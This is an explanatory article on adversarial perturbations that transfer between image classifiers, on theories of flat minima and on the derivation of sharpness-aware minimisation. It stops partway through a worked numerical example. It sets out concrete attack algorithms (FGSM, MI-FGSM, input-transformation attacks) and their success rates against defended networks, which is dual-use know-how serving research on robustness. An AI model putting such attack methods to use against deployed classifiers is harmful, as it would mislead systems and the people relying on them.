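# Sharpness-aware minimisation and adversarial perturbations that transfer to unseen neural networks

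## Adversarial examples and attacks on networks the attacker cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The alteration, called a perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice. A perturbation computed on one network often fools others too, including networks whose weights the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transferability, and since 2022 some have tried to increase it by adapting sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that its error stays low even when its weights shift a little. The adapted attacks search for perturbed images that still fool the network when their pixels shift a little.

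### The loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class. Its loss on an image, written $J(x, y)$ for an image $x$ with true label $y$, measures how wrong that output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

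Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, so researchers measure the computation an attack needs by counting these passes, also called gradient evaluations.

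In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first adversarial examples for deep networks and reported that they transfer to other networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, images made to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a separately trained network with layers of 100 units. Random noise about one and a half times as strong caused no errors on the second network. The examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

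*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If the model has weights $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ shifts its output by $w^\top\eta$. When no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest shift comes from $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which changes every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the output. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The total shift therefore grows with image size even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values. Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same reasoning to apply.

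### What the attacker knows and wants

Attacks differ in how much the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients. In a query-based attack, the attacker has neither, but can submit images and see the network's outputs. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) state in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* that such attacks usually need hundreds or even thousands of queries. A transfer attack needs no such queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on a known network, the surrogate, and then tries it on an unseen one, the target model.

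These settings can overlap. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers who use queries to train a copy of the target and then attack the copy. It puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer from one network to another at anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the networks and the data.

Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) identifies them as the case where transfer falls furthest below white-box performance.

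### The standard gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument, takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. If the loss really were linear within the budget, this step would be the best possible one. Since it is not, the iterative version (I-FGSM) takes $T$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

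$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}$$

Clipping sets any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With the common step size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, no pixel can exceed the budget, so clipping changes nothing. I-FGSM comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which also showed that many adversarial images still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone camera.

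Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as I-FGSM but starts from a random point inside the budget. Kurakin and colleagues call the name confusing, because I-FGSM also projects its results back into the allowed region and the two methods differ only in their starting point. A targeted attack uses the same rules but replaces the true label with the chosen one and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss on the chosen label falls.

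Taking more steps strengthens a white-box attack but can make it transfer less well. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed perturbations on Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, and tested them on its successor, Inception-v4. One step of FGSM fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and Inception-v4 28.2% of the time. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 100% of the time but Inception-v4 only 22.8% of the time. They say that FGSM "underfits" the surrogate, while I-FGSM "overfits" it by settling on a local maximum of the loss that other networks do not share.

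Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The running total starts at $g_0 = 0$. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over at each step, and the division keeps a single large gradient from dominating. With $\mu = 1$ and ten steps, success on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8% with no drop in success on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM, and suggested that this steadiness carries the image past poor local maxima. They also suggested that steadier steps produce a larger overall perturbation, though still within the limit per pixel, and that size alone may help it transfer.

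Later attacks change the gradient added to the running total. The Nesterov attack (NI), from *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019), first steps ahead along the accumulated direction and computes the gradient there. The variance-tuned attack (VMI), from *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021), adds a correction to the current gradient. The correction is calculated at the previous step, as the average gradient of randomly chosen neighbours minus the gradient of the point itself. Enhanced momentum (EMI) averages gradients from several points along the previous gradient's direction. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still lists FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and the Nesterov attack as the typical methods of this kind.

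Another family leaves the update rule alone and alters the image before the network sees it:

- Diverse inputs (DI) randomly resize and pad the image at each step.
- Translation invariance (TI) approximates an average over shifted copies by blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel.
- Scale invariance (SI) averages gradients over copies whose pixel values the attacker has divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on.
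- Admix blends in images from other classes while keeping the original label.

Lin and colleagues explain why this might work. They found that the loss of four standard networks barely changed when they multiplied all pixel values by a factor between 0.1 and 1.3. Scaling an image this way before passing it to a network therefore gives the attacker, in effect, a second network of similar accuracy without further training.

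### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images into the training of an MNIST classifier and cut its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method a general form, with $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation:

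$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

The inner problem finds the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer problem adjusts the weights in response. SAM has the same two-level form, but its inner problem finds the worst perturbation of the weights. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem when they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% accurate against transferred attacks.

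On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, researchers at first used single-step attacks, which take little compute, for the inner problem. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained this way can reach a low training loss by developing sharp curvature around each image, so that a single gradient no longer points to the damaging perturbations. Those perturbations still exist, and an attacker can find them using another network. An Inception-v3 model trained with single-step attacks had an error rate of 26.6% under a white-box single-step attack, but 36.3% when the same kind of perturbation was computed on an undefended Inception-v4. Tramèr and colleagues therefore added perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. Papers on transfer mark the resulting models with the suffix "ens" and use them as the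 difficult targets.

Those models are harder to fool but far from immune. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined translation invariance with diverse inputs, attacked four ordinary networks at once, and fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

### The usual test

Most papers on transfer use much the same experiment. They take 1,000 images, allow each pixel to change by at most 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, run ten steps of size 1.6 on one surrogate, and report the percentage of the resulting images that each target misclassifies, called the attack success rate. The images often come from the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues describe. Its organisers gathered pictures that no public dataset had used, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Other papers draw 1,000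 images from ImageNet's validation set and keep those that all, or nearly all, of the networks classify correctly. Qin and colleagues run 400 steps instead of ten and add a vision transformer, a network with a very different architecture, to the targets.

Ge and colleagues ran the attacks described above on Inception-v3, with these success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained |
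|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 100.0 | 51.0 | 10.9 |
| NI | 100.0 | 61.4 | 11.5 |
| VMI | 100.0 | 74.8 | 25.0 |
| EMI | 100.0 | 80.7 | 17.0 |
| DI | 99.7 | 72.2 | 16.4 |
| TI | 99.9 | 51.6 | 20.5 |
| SI | 100.0 | 70.5 | 22.0 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 78.6 | 24.1 |

In the first row, MI-FGSM always fools the network used to compute the perturbation, but it fails about half the time on a close relative and about nine times in ten on a defended model. All this work is meant to close that gap. The ranking of the attacks depends on the target. TI scores about the same as MI on Inception-v4 but nearly twice as high on the defended network, and EMI beats VMI on Inception-v4 but loses to it on the defended network. The attacks also need different amounts of computation, since MI computes one gradient per step and VMI computes 21.

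Attack success rates are hard to compare across papers. For MI-FGSM with the same surrogate, budget and number of steps, Dong and colleagues reported 48.8% on Inception-v4 and 7.8% on the defended model, while Wang and He reported 43.6% and 6.2%. Repeated runs by Ge and colleagues varied by about half a point or less, so random variation between runs probably does not explain the difference. The papers used different images, and their copies of the networks may also differ. A gain of five points is therefore informative only when the baseline comes from the same paper.

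*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human viewers, rejected the competition set because some pictures carry watermarks or look edited. It also objected that the set forces all pictures to one size, and that an attacker is credited with a success whenever the network already misclassifies the clean image.

### Transfer as a kind of generalisation

Dong and colleagues ended their paper by comparing making an adversarial example to training a network, and transferability to generalisation, the ability of a trained network to handle data it has not seen. Later work adopted this analogy almost as a premise. Lin and colleagues spelled it out in 2019: the perturbed image corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the target models to the test data. In these terms, an attack that scores 100% on the surrogate and 22.8% elsewhere has overfitted.

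The analogy suggests that whatever helps networks generalise should help perturbations transfer, and several techniques borrowed from training have worked. Momentum and Nesterov's method came from the optimisers used in training, and input transformations correspond to data augmentation. Using more surrogates corresponds to using more training data. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 together, they fooled Inception-v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% to 69.8% when they attacked only one of the three. Likewise, if networks generalise better at flat minima of the training loss, perturbations might transfer better at flat maxima.

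The comparison between transfer and generalisation is only an analogy. The theory of generalisation usually assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. An attacker with one surrogate has a training set of size one, and researchers pick the targets by hand, often from the same family of architectures. If one technique for improving generalisation also improves transfer, that is only weak evidence that another will.

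Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) provided more direct evidence in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They first noted that transfer between two networks is asymmetric. Iterative attacks made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain transfer, and something about the surrogate must also matter.

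Their candidate was the roughness of the surrogate's loss around the image. Two accurate networks should agree on the broad shape of that surface, they reasoned, but each has small ripples of its own, and a gradient taken at one point mostly follows the ripples. They replaced it with the average gradient over random neighbours:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla J(x+\xi_i),\qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

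As $m$ grew, this average pointed closer to the direction of the target's own gradient. For one image, ResNet-34's gradient was also split into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small step along either changed ResNet-34's answer, but only steps along the averaged direction readily changed DenseNet-121's.

The attack that used the averaged gradient did far better than the ordinary attack when Wu and colleagues gave each 100 gradient evaluations per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps, while the averaged one took five steps with 20 neighbours each. Averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% from VGG-13 to ResNet-152. Overfitting over the 100 steps does not seem to have weakened the ordinary attack, since its success rate from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 was 62.2% with 100 steps and 58.7% with five. The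 noise had to be large enough to smooth out the ripples but small enough to preserve the useful signal.

These experiments changed the attack but not the surrogate. They show that averaging over a neighbourhood helps perturbations transfer, which fits the rough-surface explanation but does not prove that roughness is the cause. The averaged perturbations also survived rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones, although the attack had optimised them only against random noise. Wu and colleagues noted a precedent in training, where Chaudhari and colleagues had smoothed the loss over a network's weights to find solutions that generalise better.

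## Flat minima and generalisation, 1997 to 2019

The idea that perturbations might transfer better at flat maxima is adapted from the claim that a trained network generalises better if its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. A solution with this property is called a flat minimum. At a sharp minimum, small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot.

### Fewer bits to describe

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued for such minima from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that needs the fewest bits in total to specify it and correct its errors. Few short descriptions exist, so one that fits many training examples probably reflects a real pattern rather than luck.

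To count the bits, they drew a box around the solution. Its half-width $\Delta w_i$ along each axis is the amount by which weight $i$ can move while the network's outputs stay nearly the same. To describe a weight, one halves the range of possible values again and again, writes down one bit each time to record which half holds the weight, and stops when the remaining interval fits inside the box. Up to a constant, the whole network then takes

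$$-\sum_i \log_2 \Delta w_i$$

bits. Doubling the tolerance on one weight saves one bit, and doubling it on a million weights saves a million.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added an approximation of this count to the training error and called the method flat minimum search. In one test, they trained small networks on 200 noisy points from two classes, where no classifier could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks exceeded that limit by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten trained with flat minimum search exceeded it by at most 0.25. The method also left only one of the 20 hidden units in use, so the test does not separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network.

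### Large batches and sharp minima

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of training examples at each step. Larger batches are easier to spread over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them often generalise less well. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, suggested that large batches lead to sharp minima.

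They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training data, five times each, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights $w$ for the highest training loss $L$:

$$\frac{\max_{v} L(w+v)-L(w)}{1+L(w)}\times 100,\qquad |v_i|\le 0.001\,(|w_i|+1)$$

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but test accuracy and sharpness differed:

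| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
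| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference between small-batch and large-batch training to noise. The errors in a gradient estimated from a small batch can push the weights out of a narrow basin but not out of a wide one. They also tried starting with small batches and then switching to large ones. Switching after a few passes through the data still gave sharp minima and poor accuracy, but switching later gave flatter minima and better accuracy.

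Their appendix contains results that fit the explanation less well. When they trained on randomly shifted, rotated and flipped images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The gap had closed, yet the large-batch sharpness was still 469. On the speech data, taking several optimisation steps per batch raised large-batch accuracy from 59.5% to 61.9% but also tripled sharpness to 928.

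Batch size also changes how often the weights are updated. With 50,000 images, one pass through the data gives about 195 updates at a batch size of 256, but only ten when each batch holds a tenth of the images. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the generalisation gap to this shortage of updates and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), researchers have trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, by increasing the learning rate gradually at first and scaling it in proportion to batch size. Large batches therefore need not generalise badly, and Keskar and colleagues' main comparison cannot show whether sharpness caused the loss of accuracy or only accompanied it.

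They also considered attacking sharpness directly, by minimising the worst loss near the weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v)$$

They judged that this would take far too much computation because each step would require solving a large optimisation problem. SAM, introduced in 2020, approximates the same objective with much less computation.

### From flatness to a bound on test error

PAC-Bayes theory gives a more formal reason to expect flat minima to generalise. It bounds the error of a network whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution.

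One first chooses a distribution $P$ over the weights without looking at the training data. After training, one chooses a second distribution $Q$, for example the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. Let $\hat e(Q)$ be the average training error of networks drawn from $Q$, and $e(Q)$ their average error on new data. For $m$ independent training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e(Q)\;\le\;\hat e(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}$$

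The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, is the complexity term. It measures how far $Q$ has moved from the distribution chosen in advance. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, centred at the trained weights $w$ and the starting weights $w_0$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Doubling $\sigma$ divides this term by four, but the added noise also raises the average training loss. Near a minimum, the increase is about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature along all the weights. At a flat minimum the trace is small, so $Q$ can include a lot of noise without raising the training loss much, and the bound is lower.

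Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this argument to compute numerical bounds. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Starting from the trained weights, they used gradient descent to adjust the centre of $Q$ and the amount of noise on each weight, lowering the bound as far as they could. They centred $P$ on the random initial weights.

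One network had 471,000 parameters and a test error of 1.8%. With noise added, its training error was 2.8% and its test error 3.4%, and the theoretical upper bound on that test error was 16.1%. Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter inequality than the one above, which would give about 24%. Across six architectures, the largest with 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. Classical bounds based on the number of parameters are uninformative for networks of this size. When Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise, the complexity term was 39 times as large and the bound exceeded 100%.

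These bounds are several times the true error, and they apply to the noisy network, not the one SGD produced. Flatness also affects only part of each bound. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues argued that low sharpness cannot ensure generalisation on its own and must be combined with a measure of weight size.

### The rescaling objection

The size of the weights also matters because it affects how sharp a minimum looks. In most image classifiers, each hidden unit is a ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of its inputs. If $z$ doubles, so does the output. One can therefore multiply all the weights in one layer by a positive number $\alpha$, divide those in the next layer by $\alpha$, and leave the network's function unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep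 Nets* that this rescaling can make a minimum look as sharp as one likes.

A network with two positive weights is enough to see the problem. It computes $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$, which equals $w_1w_2\max(0,x)$. With a single training example, whose input and target are both 1, the squared error is

$$L=(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

Every pair of weights with product 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. At any of them the Hessian is

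$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2w_2^2 & 2\\ 2 & 2w_1^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{tr}(H)=2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

At $(1, 1)$ the trace is 4, and at $(10, 0.1)$ it is 200.02. The determinant is zero, so the trace also equals the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ raises the loss from 0 to 0.01 at the first point and from 0 to 1 at the second. Yet without this change the two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well.

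Dinh and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent with arbitrarily high curvature. The worst loss within a fixed radius can be inflated just as easily, by shrinking one layer until the neighbourhood includes a network with that layer set to zero, which gives the same output for every input. They interpreted Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness as the volume of the whole connected low-loss region. This volume is infinite for every non-trivial minimum, because the region extends without limit through equivalent weights, so by this measure all such minima are equally flat.

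Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes do better in the small example. Moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ makes the tolerance on $w_1$ ten times wider and the tolerance on $w_2$ ten times narrower, so the number of bits stays the same. This holds only because each layer has one weight; if one layer had more weights than the other, the number of bits would also change.

The PAC-Bayes bound still holds after rescaling the weights, but with equal noise on every weight it can be much weaker for one set of weights than for another that computes the same function. A high sharpness value therefore does not show that a network generalises badly.

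Despite this objection, sharpness and generalisation may still be linked among networks that people actually train. Dinh and colleagues accepted that good minima tend to be flatter. Gradient descent also distinguishes between equivalent minima, because it can settle stably at one only if its step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature there. That limit is 0.5 at $(1, 1)$ but just under 0.01 at $(10, 0.1)$. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) studied networks of this kind, with one weight per layer, and found that each valley of equivalent minima has a single flattest point, which is $(1, 1)$ in the example.

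Rescaling is less of a problem for perturbed images, because different pixel values make a different image and the perturbation budget fixes the units. But Dinh and colleagues pointed out that preprocessing the input can greatly change the size of the gradient, so a measure of flatness over pixels still depends on how one represents the image.

### Measuring sharpness relative to the weights

An obvious fix is to consider proportional changes in the weights. If $w_1$ grows by a fraction $a$ and $w_2$ by a fraction $b$, the loss in the example becomes $((1+a)(1+b)-1)^2$ at both points.

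Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, derived a measure of this kind from the PAC-Bayes bound. They gave each layer $l$ its own noise variance $\sigma_l^2$. With $W_l$ for the layer's weights, $H_l$ for the sum of its diagonal entries in the Hessian and $c$ for a constant, the part of the bound that depends on the noise is approximately

$$\sum_l\left(H_l\,\sigma_l^2+\frac{\|W_l\|^2}{c\,\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

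The first part grows with the noise and the second shrinks. Choosing the best variance for each layer leaves a quantity proportional to

$$\sum_l \|W_l\|\sqrt{H_l}$$

Multiplying a layer's weights by $\alpha$ multiplies $\|W_l\|$ by $\alpha$ and divides $\sqrt{H_l}$ by $\alpha$, so their product stays the same. In the worked example, the sum is $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, at both points.

Rescaling a single hidden unit, rather than a whole layer, can still change this measure, so Tsuzuku and colleagues extended it to the rows and columns of each weight matrix. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels, the extended measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test performance), compared with 0.71 for the trace of the Hessian. However, random labels produce an unusually wide range of gaps, so the test provides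 little evidence about networks trained on correct labels.

*Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) proposed another measure that does not change under rescaling. More general changes of coordinates can still alter such measures. To address this, *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance by how much the network's predictions change. None of these proposals has become standard, and Josz (2025) notes in *On the geometry of flat minima* that researchers still have no agreed definition of flatness.

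### Forty measures compared

By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of measures to predict generalisation, but had tested most of them on only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared 40 of these measures. They varied seven training choices, including batch size, learning rate, depth and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). With three options for each choice, they had 2,187 combinations to train on CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at the same loss, so that differences in training loss could not account for differences in generalisation.

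For each measure, they changed one training choice at a time and checked whether the measure ranked the resulting networks in the same order as the generalisation gap. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. These are averages over the seven choices:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.398 |
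| PAC-Bayes bound with random noise | 0.360 |
| Path norm (weights multiplied along each route through the network) | 0.311 |
| Variation in the gradient at the end of training | 0.292 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.154 |
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms (the most each can stretch its input) | −0.434 |

The sharpness measures did best overall. The best one beat the true generalisation gap with a little random noise added, which scored 0.487. This best measure is close to the one Keskar and colleagues had used, and it allows larger changes to larger weights, as the rescaling objection would suggest. But scaling did not help every measure, as a scaled version that used random noise instead of the worst case scored 0.315, below the unscaled bound. Jiang and colleagues also removed the weight norm from the original bounds and saw little difference,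 although Neyshabur and colleagues had argued that sharpness needs it.

An average score can hide failures in particular settings, such as when only the dropout rate changed. There the worst-case sharpness bound scored −0.359, so it tended to rank the networks in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues had also tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that each of 24 such measures always ranked networks in the wrong order in at least one setting. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, report that some cases remain unexplained even when sharpness is paired with a measure of complexity.

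They also measured sharpness after training and did not try to reduce it. They had considered training networks to score well on each measure, but worried that a failure would be hard to interpret, because the optimiser might not have reached the flat solutions or ordinary training might already favour them. An improvement would be easier to interpret, though it could have causes other than flatness.

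## Sharpness-aware minimisation from 2020: derivation, results and later doubts

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, a method that trains networks to be flat instead of measuring their sharpness afterwards. SAM aims to minimise the highest training loss within a small radius of the weights, the objective that Keskar and colleagues had judged to require too much computation. It needs only two gradient evaluations per step, because it estimates the worst nearby weights from one gradient instead of searching for them. Networks trained with SAM usually make fewer errors on new data, but researchers still dispute whether flatness is the reason.

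### The bound behind the method

Let $L(w)$ be the average loss on $n$ training examples, $L_{\text{test}}(w)$ the expected loss on new data, and $k$ the number of weights. For any radius $\rho$, Foret and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L_{\text{test}}(w)\le\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(w+v)+\sqrt{\frac{k\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log n}{k}}\big)^2\Big)+4\log\frac{n}{\delta}+c}{n-1}}$$

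where $c$ grows only logarithmically with $n$ and $k$. The square root increases with $\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2$, so they abbreviated it to $h(\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)$. Adding and subtracting $L(w)$ then splits the right-hand side into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(w+v)-L(w)}_{\text{sharpness}}\;+\;\underbrace{L(w)}_{\text{training loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{h\big(\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2\big)}_{\text{size of the weights}}$$

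The proof starts from the PAC-Bayes inequality with Gaussian noise. That inequality covers only the noisy network, so the proof needs two more steps to reach a statement about $w$ itself. First, Foret and colleagues assumed that adding noise does not lower the test loss on average, which they expect to hold at the end of training but not for every $w$. Second, they replaced the average training loss over the noise with the maximum over the ball of radius $\rho$. This is valid because noise with standard deviation of about $\rho/\sqrt{k}$ per weight stays within the ball with probability at least $1-1/\sqrt n$, and an average over the ball cannot exceed the maximum. The replacement loosens the bound, so the argument supports robustness to random noise at least as well as robustness to the worst perturbation.

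The bound is also too loose to be informative for a real network. According to the proof, its right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever $\|w\|_2^2>\rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. For a network with ten weights per training example, this happens once $\|w\|_2$ passes $0.7\rho$. At $\rho=0.05$, the bound could be informative only if the whole weight vector had a length below 0.035, far shorter than in any practical network.

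The rest of the case for SAM is heuristic. The exact form of $h$ depends on details of the proof, so Foret and colleagues replaced it with weight decay, a standard penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ that keeps weights small:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v\|_p\le\rho}L(w+v)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

In the theorem, a larger radius $\rho$ raises the sharpness and lowers $h$, so one could choose $\rho$ by balancing the two. The penalty that replaces $h$ in practice does not depend on $\rho$, which removes this trade-off, so one has to choose the radius by trial. The method also allows norms other than the Euclidean one, which the theorem does not cover.

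### From the objective to the algorithm

Each training step has to solve the inner problem, the search for the worst $v$. Let $g=\nabla L(w)$. For small $v$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+v^\top g$$

Maximising a linear function over a ball has an exact solution, known from the theory of dual norms. With $1/p+1/q=1$, it is

$$\hat v=\rho\;\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\,|g|^{q-1}}{\big(\|g\|_q^q\big)^{1/p}}$$

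with the power taken element by element. For the 2-norm this reduces to $\hat v=\rho\,g/\|g\|_2$, a step of length $\rho$ straight up the gradient. For the maximum norm it reduces to $\hat v=\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which is the FGSM step applied to weights instead of pixels. Foret and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 and got better accuracy with the 2-norm.

The outer problem needs the gradient of $L(w+\hat v(w))$ with respect to $w$. By the chain rule,

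$$\nabla_w L(w+\hat v(w))=\nabla L(w+\hat v)+\Big(\frac{d\hat v}{dw}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla L(w+\hat v)$$

Since $\hat v$ is itself built from a gradient, its derivative contains the Hessian. Software can compute the last term without storing the whole Hessian, but this takes extra time, so SAM drops it. The update becomes

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L\Big(w_t+\rho\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and weight decay adds its own small term. SAM takes the gradient at the perturbed weights but applies it to the original ones.

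The two-weight loss from the rescaling example, $L=(w_1w_2-1)^2$, shows one update in numbers. Its gradient is $2(w_1w_2-1)\,(w_2,w_1)$. Take $w=(1.5,\,0.8)$, $\rho=0.17$ and $\eta=0.05$.

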